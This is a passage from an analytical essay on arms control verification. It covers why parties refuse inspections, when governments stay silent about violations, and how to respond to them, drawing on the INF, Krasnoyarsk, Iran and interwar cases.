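The visits could not show what was happening at other sites. At about the same time, North Korea was acquiring equipment from Pakistan for enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. The United States also compensated North Korea for access to a place that turned out to be empty, which gave North Korea a reason to demand compensation again. Koch and colleagues see a general shift from threats to inducements in American policy after the Agreed Framework. When access depends on compensation, a refusal is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the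 offer was too low.

Even so, the visits were probably better than the alternative. If the United States had acted on its suspicion and abandoned the Agreed Framework in 1998, a false alarm could have led North Korea to restart its known plutonium plants.

### Why an innocent party may refuse

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), describe a conflict between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying. But the same monitoring can reveal where a state keeps its forces or how it protects its leaders, which an enemy could use in an attack. If proving compliance would expose too much, a state may prefer no agreement, even if it has no wish to cheat.

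In Iraq after 1991, for example, inspectors looking for weapons had to investigate the security services that hid the weapons and also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of their buildings. Iraq therefore had a reason to keep inspectors away from such places whether or not it had weapons, and it turned out to have no stockpiles left.

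The United States faced the same conflict. In 1984 it proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections "anywhere, anytime". When the Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States was arguing for delays and restricted access. Managed access came largely from such concerns.

Refusal is still evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on what the monitoring party asked to see. Suppose the probability of a violation is 30% before the request, and that managed access makes innocent parties much more willing to let inspectors in but also tempts some violators to let them in and try to hide the evidence.

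| Access requested | Innocent parties that refuse | Violators that refuse | Probability of a violation after refusal | Probability after acceptance, before inspectors look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30% | 90% | 56% | 6% |
| Managed | 5% | 50% | 81% | 18% |

If an inspection protects the inspected party's secrets, a refusal therefore looks worse, but an acceptance is less reassuring, so the inspectors still have to search carefully. The monitoring party can also test a claim of secrecy by asking the inspected party to suggest another way to settle the same question. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a state that proposes less than full access to make every reasonable effort to agree on an alternative. In 1993, North Korea might have been hiding military secrets at the two sites, but it offered no convincing way to check the waste without revealing them.

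*Technology and politics* reports that some American officials wanted to treat any refusal of an inspection as a violation. The Soviet Union foresaw this during the SALT I talks and objected to inspections by request because refusing one would have political consequences, even though the proposal would not have counted refusal as a breach. An agreement should specify in advance which refusals violate it. The IAEA's rules did this well enough for its board to reach a finding in two months.

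### Halting the activity meanwhile

In the first section's example, an operator that restarts a halted training run needs less than 12 days to complete it. If the monitoring party waited 10 days for an answer and then five days for access to the site, as it might under the chemical weapons rules, the run would finish before inspectors got in. A precautionary pause prevents this, though it requires stronger evidence than a request for clarification does.

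The SCC arranged something close to a pause in 1976. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union could put new missile submarines into service only if it dismantled older launchers. When it fell behind on 41 of them, the United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until it had dismantled them. The Soviet Union agreed, complied, and finished the work by 1 June. The pause was easy to check, had a clear end, and gave the Soviet Union a reason to finish quickly.

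A pause with vaguer terms can help the inspected party stall. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment while the IAEA investigated its past secret work. The two sides then argued over what the suspension covered. Iran kept making centrifuge parts for months and completed a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said the calm created by the talks had allowed Iran to finish the plant.

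The suspension had some value, since Iran did very little enrichment until early 2006 and inspectors learned a good deal in the meantime. But the Europeans had not settled at the start which related work also had to stop. Listing that work has a drawback, because the inspected party learns which steps the monitoring party considers most important, and perhaps which ones it can see.

The monitoring party can stall too. It has little reason to finish its investigation once the activity has stopped, while an innocent operator loses money every day. A fixed end date would protect the operator, but it would also let a violator block the inspectors until that date. One solution is to limit the pause to, say, 20 days, and count only the days on which the inspectors have the access they are entitled to.

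## Declaring a violation, and why governments keep silent

Once inspectors have seen all they will see, someone has to decide what to say about it. A finding can make a stronger or weaker claim, so there are options besides accusing and staying quiet.

Each charge added to an accusation makes the whole accusation less likely to be true. Suppose inspectors visit the data centre from the first section and conclude there is a 90% chance the operator trained a model there. If it did, there is an 80% chance the work counts as training under the agreement's wording. If it does count, there is a 70% chance the managers knew they were breaking the rules. The probability that the operator broke the agreement is then 72%, and the probability that it did so knowingly is about 50%.

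A finding of a violation usually doesn't need to address intent. Intent matters more when governments choose a response, since a company that misread a rule needs different treatment from one that lied. An inspected party can also correct a breach more easily if it doesn't have to admit that the breach was deliberate.

The body that makes the finding also needs a standard of proof, which is how sure it must be before it declares a violation. Arms control treaties seldom set one. The OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria requires "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Governments sometimes state their confidence instead. In January 1984 the Reagan administration said the radar near Krasnoyarsk was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. A qualifier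 lets the accused party point to the accuser's doubt, but other governments need to know whether the accuser is 60% or 99% sure because they have their own thresholds for acting.

### Inspectors and councils

The IAEA's inspectors report facts, but its board may choose not to declare a violation. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. Inspectors reported that some of it had reached 77% uranium-235, close to weapons grade, and that other scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, noting that the quantities were small and the experiments had apparently stopped. A year later it found Iran, whose secret work was far larger, in non-compliance.

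The board had sensible reasons to treat the two countries differently, but South Korea was also popular and had powerful allies. A council can consider how serious a breach is and what a finding might provoke, which inspectors are badly placed to judge, but this discretion also lets its members protect an ally. If the inspectors publish their facts first, outsiders can at least see what the council chose to overlook.

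Inspectors also rely more than they used to on information they did not collect themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that the IAEA had become less reliant on its own field inspections over the previous two decades, and that people inside the agency were again debating how it should judge compliance. An inspector can describe how she took a sample but may know little about how a government obtained a document.

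Whoever makes the finding has to decide how much evidence to publish. Iklé wanted evidence that would strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how the United States fell well short of that standard in 1998, when it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that the factory had been involved in weapons work.

### Reasons to say nothing

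Sometimes a government is silent because its analysts have honestly misjudged the evidence, as the British did with the *Bismarck*. But governments have also kept quiet about breaches they were fairly sure of.

Many governments fear losing the source of their evidence, because publishing it reveals even more to the violator than asking a question privately. Thomas Moore, a former Republican arms control adviser in the US Senate, writes in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that a government can do little more than assert a violation if its only proof is too sensitive to share. The government may then appear to carry on as if the limit still mattered.

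An accusation can also endanger a new agreement. In 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, Senator Steve Symms proposed keeping the treaty from taking effect until President Reagan certified that the Soviet Union was complying with all its other arms control commitments. Reagan had publicly accused the Soviet Union of several violations, so he could hardly have certified this. His administration opposed the proposal, and the Senate rejected it.

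In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so despite growing intelligence about Pakistan's weapons programme, until Bush declined to in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

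A government may also keep silent because it has no response ready. Once it announces a violation, its public and its allies will ask what it plans to do. It may also expect little support from other countries. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

### Fear that others will follow

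In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments also keep silent because exposing one violation may cause more. Through what they call the threat mechanism, a neighbour that learns of a secret weapons programme may start its own in self-defence. Through the pessimism mechanism, states that face no direct danger may conclude that cheating is common and does little harm to a country's reputation.

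Their model has three states: a possible violator, an enforcer that can detect its violations, and a third state that learns of a violation only if the enforcer reveals it. Let b be what the third state would gain by breaking the rules, d the extra security it would gain by doing so if the violator is armed, and Ω the value it places on its own compliance. The enforcer faces a dilemma when

b < Ω < b + d

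The third state then complies if it knows the other state is complying, and cheats if it knows the other state is cheating. With invented values of 2 for b, 3 for d and 4 for Ω, complying is worth 4 to the third state. Cheating is worth 2 if the other state is complying and 5 if it is cheating. If the enforcer reveals nothing and the third state thinks the probability of a hidden violation is r, cheating is worth 2 + 3r, so the third state complies as long as r is below two-thirds.

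The enforcer should reveal the violation if publicity would make the violator back down, or if the third state would comply even after learning of it. Otherwise, hiding the violation prevents the third state from committing a second one. The model assumes that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so it captures self-defence much better than pessimism. The evidence for pessimism comes from sociology and from American government documents.

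Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to study how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes. All 13 cases fit their prediction:

| What American officials expected | Low risk that others would follow | High risk that others would follow |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would probably back down | Algeria, Libya: revealed | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan: revealed |
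| The violator would probably not back down | Argentina, Brazil: revealed | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa: concealed |

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Some officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and later build their own weapons, and State Department planners feared that other countries would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. That September Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret. The *New York Times* reported its existence in 1970, but neither government confirmed it.

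The United States had much more influence over South Korea, which it caught pursuing a bomb in 1975. It threatened to cut military aid and made loans for nuclear power conditional on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea suspended its formal weapons programme in December 1976.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carnegie and Carson count private talks with other governments and authorised leaks as revealing a violation. In South Korea's case, American officials spoke quietly to possible suppliers and leaked to newspapers, but avoided officially criticising an ally. Under a stricter definition, this case would count partly as concealment. Carnegie and Carson also concede that other motives could explain the American silence about Pakistan.

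Washington also concealed the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and this counts against the suspicion that it was simply protecting its friends. The best evidence for the predicted reasons is that officials gave them in private, where they had little need to make their silence look respectable.

Concealment becomes less useful once other states know about it. If the third state in the example learns that the enforcer hides violations, silence no longer reassures it, and r may rise above two-thirds even when nobody is cheating. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of hidden violations partly explains why states strengthened the IAEA in the 1990s, after Iraq's defeat exposed a programme that the United States had kept quiet about.

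### Passing intelligence to inspectors

Other governments want to expose a violation but fear that doing so would endanger their sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can help them if it can keep secrets. Suppose a spy reports a hidden laboratory. The spy's government can tell inspectors where to look, and the inspectors can then publish results from their own samples without revealing the spy's report. The inspected party may still wonder how the inspectors chose the building, but they can make this harder to guess by also visiting several others.

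Carnegie and Carson found that once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to know how much of that fall the sharing caused, because the Cold War had also ended and the IAEA had gained wider inspection rights. This sharing gives influence to states with large intelligence services, since they choose which suspects the inspectors hear about.

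*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes sharing intelligence with an international body as risky for both sides but critical to verification. The government may lose a source if the body leaks the intelligence, and the body may lose its reputation for independence or receive false information from a government that wants a rival accused.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, so when Russia later began testing a new cruise missile, the United States could rely only on its own intelligence.

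The dates of the tests and of the first American suspicions come from American officials, and Russia denies that it ever tested a banned missile. Most of the later dates come from NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
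| By the end of 2011 | American officials see a possible violation |
| May 2013 | The United States first questions Russia |
| 17 January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly declares a violation |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets at American request |
| Early 2017 | American officials say Russia has deployed the missile |
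| 29 November 2017 | An American official publicly names the missile, the 9M729 |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States gives Russia 60 days to comply, and NATO declares a material breach |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives formal notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect |

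In a brief finding in July 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a missile banned by the INF Treaty, without specifying which of these it had done. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that the State Department had neither described the missile nor cited its evidence. In private, American officials gave Russia more detail, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved. Russia said it could not tell which missile they meant.

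The evidence was harder to judge than the finding suggested. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave a much fuller account, which his office published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia had fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it did not limit missiles with ranges below 500 km. The tests together showed a violation only if both used the same missile, which American analysts had to establish from a distance.

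The United States may have been properly careful. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, argues in Brookings' *Calling foul* that the Obama administration did not want to find a violation and would have waited if it had any doubt. He admits he could not check the evidence himself, but he treats the administration's reluctance as a reason to believe its accusation.

An accusation can be much stronger evidence of a violation when it comes from a government that is reluctant to make one. Suppose a reluctant government announces 60% of real violations and wrongly accuses 1% of innocent parties, while an eager government announces 90% and wrongly accuses 15%. If the probability of a violation was 20% beforehand, an accusation from the reluctant government raises it to 94%, but one from the eager government raises it only to 60%. The reluctant government's silence is less reassuring, because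 it lowers the probability to 9%, while the eager government's silence lowers it to 3%.

The administration had other reasons for caution. BASIC's *Russian-U.S. nuclear arms control malaise*, a February 2014 commentary, warned that an overly punitive reaction could harm cooperation with Russia on Iran and Syria. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that withdrawing from the treaty would benefit Russia, which wanted the banned missiles more than the United States did and reportedly had not yet deployed any. He proposed giving Russia about six months to correct the problem and, if it did not, testing a new radar system in Eastern Europe that could detect cruise missiles.

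The other reading is that the administration wasted time. Moore argues that a government must respond promptly to deny the violator any benefit, and that delay damages the credibility of arms control. Some Republicans suspected that officials had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty, which the Senate approved in December 2010. Russia's tests had probably begun by then, but officials say they recognised a possible violation only in 2011. If so, they had no suspected violation to report before the Senate voted, but outsiders cannot check this without the classified records.

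The 14 months between the first question to Russia and the public finding are fairly easy to defend, because the United States was seeking an explanation for an ambiguous set of tests. It is harder to see why officials waited until 2013 to ask, since asking requires little evidence and stopping would have been easier for Russia before it had finished testing. The officials may have worried about revealing what the United States could detect.

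Asking Russia about the missile earlier might have achieved nothing. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counts more than 30 exchanges with Russian officials from 2013 onwards, and says Russia denied for over four years that the missile existed. Russia also deployed the missile after the public finding of a violation, so publicity was not enough to prevent deployment.

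Naming the missile led Russia to stop denying that the 9M729 existed and claim instead that its range was legal. In January 2019 Russia showed reporters and foreign military officers the missile's launch container and said the missile's range was 480 km. An empty container could not show how far the missile had flown, but the dispute was now about a particular weapon. The United States might have reached this point sooner if it had published the name in 2014.

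American allies also had little time to consider the evidence separately from the penalty. Trump announced the withdrawal more than a month before Coats published his account. According to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), allies led by Germany pressed for one last attempt at diplomacy, and NATO's foreign ministers agreed to declare Russia in breach. Some of them may have agreed as much to support the United States as because the evidence convinced them.

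### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

In 1936 Britain obtained physical evidence that Italy had violated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited cruisers to 10,000 tons. A fuel explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* that August, and she put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs, where the British discovered that she was well over the limit. Later published figures put the excess at about 15%.

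The British government made no public complaint. It had opposed Italy's conquest of Ethiopia and was now trying to improve relations, and it wanted Italy to join a new naval treaty. The old treaty was due to expire at the end of the year anyway. Italy could not have made a finished cruiser 1,500 tons lighter without removing much of its armour or guns, so Britain would have had to ask for some other remedy. These circumstances make the silence understandable, but they do not prove which was decisive.

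Britain's silence about the Italian cruiser probably did little direct harm, since one overweight ship barely changed the balance at sea. But British officials now had proof that a treaty partner had given a false tonnage, at a time when they were accepting Germany's figures for the *Bismarck*. Even if they had good reasons not to accuse Italy, they could have been more suspicious of other countries' declarations.

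### German rearmament in the 1920s

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany. When Britain and France threatened to occupy more German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany met many of their demands.

During 1924 the two governments hinted that they would withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that it was not. According to Koch and colleagues, the problems included a secretly rebuilt general staff, illegal training of volunteers, surplus weapons, and arms factories that Germany had failed to convert to civilian work.

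The troops stayed at first. Germany then proposed a treaty guaranteeing its western borders, and the governments signed it at Locarno in October 1925. Britain and France left the northern Rhineland soon afterwards, with most of the violations still unresolved, and withdrew the inspectors in early 1927. The League of Nations became responsible for investigating violations but did nothing.

In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, told parliament about many of the violations, including secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. His speech changed nothing, and the Allies had long known about everything he mentioned except the Soviet connection.

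France considered each breach significant, while many British officials thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about the Soviet Union and French dominance. Both governments were also tired of enforcing the treaty. Accepting some violations in return for Locarno was a reasonable gamble in 1925, when Germany was a democracy and none of the breaches had transformed its army.

The breaches mattered more together than individually. Koch and colleagues report that nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and that by 1934 parts for 12 submarines were waiting for assembly in Germany. Yet better publicity would probably not have stopped Hitler. He openly renounced the military limits in 1935, and Britain and France still took no action.

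### Making silence harder

An agreement can set a deadline for reporting suspected violations. If the deadline runs from the day analysts judge a violation probable, they can delay it by keeping their estimate just below that threshold. The deadline works better if it runs from an event that nobody can dispute, such as a refused visit or an unanswered clarification request. The monitoring party might then have 30 days to tell the agreement's council what happened, even if it has not decided what the event means.

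Annual compliance reports also help, but mainly after the first accusation. American law required such reports while officials were discussing Russia's missile in private, yet the State Department did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. It then repeated the charge every year until 2018, and dropping it without explanation would have attracted attention. To bring out concerns before the first accusation, the law would have to require the reports to list unresolved questions as well as violations. The government could describe the most sensitive questions in a classified annex, so that at least some legislators would know about them.

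Governments can prepare shareable evidence in advance. They might buy commercial satellite images of a site they first noticed with a secret satellite, or ask inspectors to take samples there. They can also prepare one version for the accused party, with enough detail to identify the activity, and another for the public. Russia already knew the name of its missile, so the name was probably less sensitive than the method the United States used to track the missile.

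Governments also keep silent when declaring a violation would commit them to a response they don't want. American law made Pakistan's aid depend on an annual certificate, so an honest answer would have ended the aid and lost the United States a partner in Afghanistan. Britain and France could not leave the Rhineland on schedule if they took their own inspectors' report seriously. To remove this reason for silence, an independent panel could decide whether there was a violation, and governments could then choose a response, including none.

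A finding that leads to no penalty can also do harm, because other states may conclude that cheating is safe. If Carnegie and Carson are right about Israel, a rule requiring immediate publication might have encouraged more countries to seek nuclear weapons. The agreement could allow the council to keep a finding confidential for 90 days while it seeks a correction, and require a recorded vote for each extension. The violator's neighbours would still have to wait for information that some of them may need for their own defence.

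## Responding once a violation is established

After declaring a violation, governments want to stop it and deter other parties from cheating. These aims can conflict, because a penalty that deters others may lead the violator to shut out the inspectors.

### Restoring and punishing

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé argued that detection alone does not deter. A state may cheat openly if it thinks it can talk other states out of responding or can tolerate their response.

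According to Roberts, Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that sanctions would last, since the injured country might not want to put its other plans at risk and the public would soon forget. He thought sanctions would need military measures to back them up, and he divided these measures into two kinds, as he had in his 1960 study. Restorative measures return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement. For example, if one state secretly tests nuclear weapons, the others start testing too. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement, for instance because its rivals build more weapons than the violation alone would justify.

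Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose an undetected violation is worth 10 to a state, having no agreement is worth 0, and the others detect 80% of violations. If they respond only by returning to the position without an agreement, cheating is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2, on average. A state to which the agreement is worth 1 will therefore cheat, even though the others will probably catch it. If they also impose a penalty of 2 when they detect a violation, the average falls to 0.4, and the state will comply.

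Letting the other parties resume the restricted activity can be a sufficient response if the violator would lose more from the agreement's collapse than it could expect to gain by violating it. But the other parties can rarely catch up immediately, and the violator keeps its lead until they do. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it regained the right to build missiles that Russia had already deployed.

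Punishment also burdens the countries that impose it. Iklé wrote that they must be ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A potential violator may reasonably doubt that they will make that sacrifice.

Roberts reassessed the argument in 2001 and pointed out that some violations leave nothing to restore. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating. Governments had more tools than in 1961, including specialised treaty bodies, sanctions aimed at particular companies, and a UN Security Council that could act as a last resort. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, thought sanctions had helped persuade its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Still, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without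 a change of government in the violating country. He thought the outcome would depend on whether the major powers cared enough about the treaties to act together. Those powers broadly agreed on the treaties' value at the time, but they have since divided over Iran.

### Managing or penalising

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that the search for better penalties started from a mistaken idea of why states break agreements. They thought states mostly sign treaties that suit them and intend to comply. In their view, breaches usually happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money, staff or control over its own companies, or the change takes longer than the treaty allows.

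Penalties do little about any of these. Trade sanctions, for example, don't help a government find illegal factories. They also hurt the countries that impose them, and they tend to look unfair because they rarely fall on powerful states. The Chayeses preferred to manage compliance by asking for reports and explanations, clarifying the rules, offering technical help and money, and keeping up the pressure until the party corrects the problem. The Soviet Union dismantled its overdue missile launchers after this kind of treatment, and the illegal CFC-11 emissions fell although the treaty parties imposed no penalty on China.

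The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually keep their treaties and that penalties are rare, but thought this might only mean that most treaties require very little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states would have done without it. If ten countries promise to cut their emissions by 5%, and would have done so without a treaty, they will all comply and no punishment will be needed. If they promise 40%, each can save a great deal by cheating, so the threat of punishment has to be larger. Countries that cannot agree on penalties may therefore choose shallow treaties, and a good record of compliance with those does not show whether a demanding treaty could survive without penalties.

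Counting how many states comply cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect the number to be high. Better evidence would come from comparing agreements that demand equally large changes but punish breaches differently. Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers comes close to such a comparison. Many captains ignored international limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, but nearly all owners obeyed later rules that required expensive equipment to prevent the discharges. Both sides can cite this result, managers because inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the equipment, and enforcers because ports could detain a ship without it. The Montreal Protocol also used both methods, paying poorer countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals and restricting trade with countries outside the treaty.

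Each side also tends to study cases that favour it. Koch and colleagues found one success in four cases and concluded that deterring a determined violator is nearly impossible, but they studied only cases in which someone had cheated. The Chayeses drew heavily on treaties that states mostly kept.

Offering help first can reveal whether a breach is deliberate or results from a lack of capacity. A government that lacks laboratories or trained inspectors has good reason to accept them, while a deliberate violator has to find new excuses for refusing. This works best when the violation is slow, as with CFC-11, because a violator close to breakout can use the offer to gain time.

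### Punishing after a bad signal

Even a formal finding may be wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how punishment can still sustain cooperation. It models a cartel whose members have agreed to keep production low. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. Whenever the price falls below a set level, all the firms go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then cooperate again.

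If the punishment is long enough, no firm in the model ever cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms all know this, but they still carry out the punishment because cheating would become profitable if they forgave low prices.

The same reasoning applies to two states with an arms agreement. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 4 to each state, a year of cheating brings the cheater an extra 5, and a year without the agreement is worth 0. Both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. Their monitoring system raises an alarm in 10% of years when both comply and 70% of years when one cheats. After an alarm, they suspend the agreement for a fixed number of years.

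| Length of suspension | Expected future loss from cheating for one year | Value of the agreement to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 36.7 |
| 3 years | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| 4 years | 5.7 | 30.5 |
| Permanent | 11.4 | 21.1 |

A suspension must last at least four years for a cheater to lose more than the 5 it gains. A permanent suspension would also deter cheating, but a single false alarm would then end the agreement for good. With four-year suspensions, the agreement is in force about 71% of the time, which is much better for both states than no agreement. If better monitoring cut false alarms from 10% to 5%, three-year suspensions would be long enough to deter cheating, and the agreement would be worth 35.7 to each state.

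Real governments would find this hard to carry out. If both are sure that an alarm was false, they will be tempted to skip the suspension, and a state that expects this has less reason to comply. The model also assumes that the cheater would lose future benefits if punished. If one year of cheating gave it a decisive advantage, the other state could not wait and punish it afterwards. If suspending the agreement would be dangerous, the parties would do better to suspend something else, such as trade or technical cooperation.

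### What the United States withheld over the Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983 American intelligence discovered one near Krasnoyarsk that was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia. Soviet diplomats said it was for tracking objects in space, although it pointed at the horizon.

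Koch and colleagues write that the United States insisted for six years that the Soviet Union tear the radar down to its foundations. Mikhail Gorbachev's government offered to stop building it if the Americans stopped modernising their radars in Greenland and England. In 1988 it offered to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. The Soviet Union had let three members of Congress visit the site in 1987. They thought it was an early-warning radar but too unfinished to count as a violation, so the visit did not settle the argument.

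In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty, but he cited Soviet violations generally, and no American military response was aimed specifically at the radar. The United States applied more specific pressure by withholding agreements that the Soviet Union wanted. Reagan refused to promise that the United States would stay in the ABM Treaty unless the Soviet Union first corrected its violations of it. In August 1988 American officials said that while the radar existed they could not conclude either START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, or an agreement on missile defence and space weapons.

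They did not apply this rule consistently. In March 1987 Reagan had called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for future ones, but he signed the INF Treaty that December while the radar was still standing.

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called it a "clear violation". The United States then relaxed its demand, agreeing to sign START once the Soviet Union had accepted the terms for eliminating the radar and made reasonable progress. The two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. In 1992 Washington agreed in principle to let Russia convert what was left of the radar into a furniture factory. Reporters found in early 1993 that the main building had shrunk from 19 storeys to five.

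Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations. Their effects are hard to separate, because Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and might have given up the radar under less pressure. An earlier Soviet government might have resisted even stronger pressure. The radar was still unfinished in 1989, so the Soviet Union gained little from the delay and the United States could be patient.

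### Iran before the strikes

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear material and experiments for almost two decades. The IAEA's board did not immediately report this to the Security Council, because Iran had agreed in October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment and was negotiating with Britain, France and Germany. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information.

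After the talks failed, Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in August 2005. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September, three years after the original disclosure. In January 2006 Iran broke the seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still visit the sites Iran had declared, but they knew less about the rest of the country.

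The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enrichment, and from December 2006 it imposed a series of sanctions. Iran instead went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. Sanctions hurt Iran much more from 2012, when the United States and Europe also restricted its oil sales and banks. They probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement, but so did the American concession that Iran could continue some enrichment.

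Under the 2015 agreement, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and limited further enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. In return, the UN lifted its sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. His main complaint was that the terms were too weak. Iran now gained much less by complying, and from 2019 it exceeded the limits in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the monitoring of the workshops. Two months later it began enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

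Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully in explaining undeclared material and activities. The board said only that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, as it had said of North Korea.

### Iran since the strikes

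Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The last two come from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) and Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

| Date | Event | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States, bombs nuclear sites | The IAEA stops inspecting and withdraws its staff |
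| 2 July 2025 | An Iranian law suspends cooperation with the IAEA | None |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree on new procedures in Cairo | Visits to undamaged sites follow |
| Late September 2025 | UN sanctions return | Some visits continue |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands information about Iran's uranium | Iran terminates the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The IAEA stops inspecting |
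| 1–3 June 2026 | Iran allows a routine inspection | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only |
| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council | Bushehr only |
| 19 November 2026 | Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" | Bushehr only during the previous quarter |

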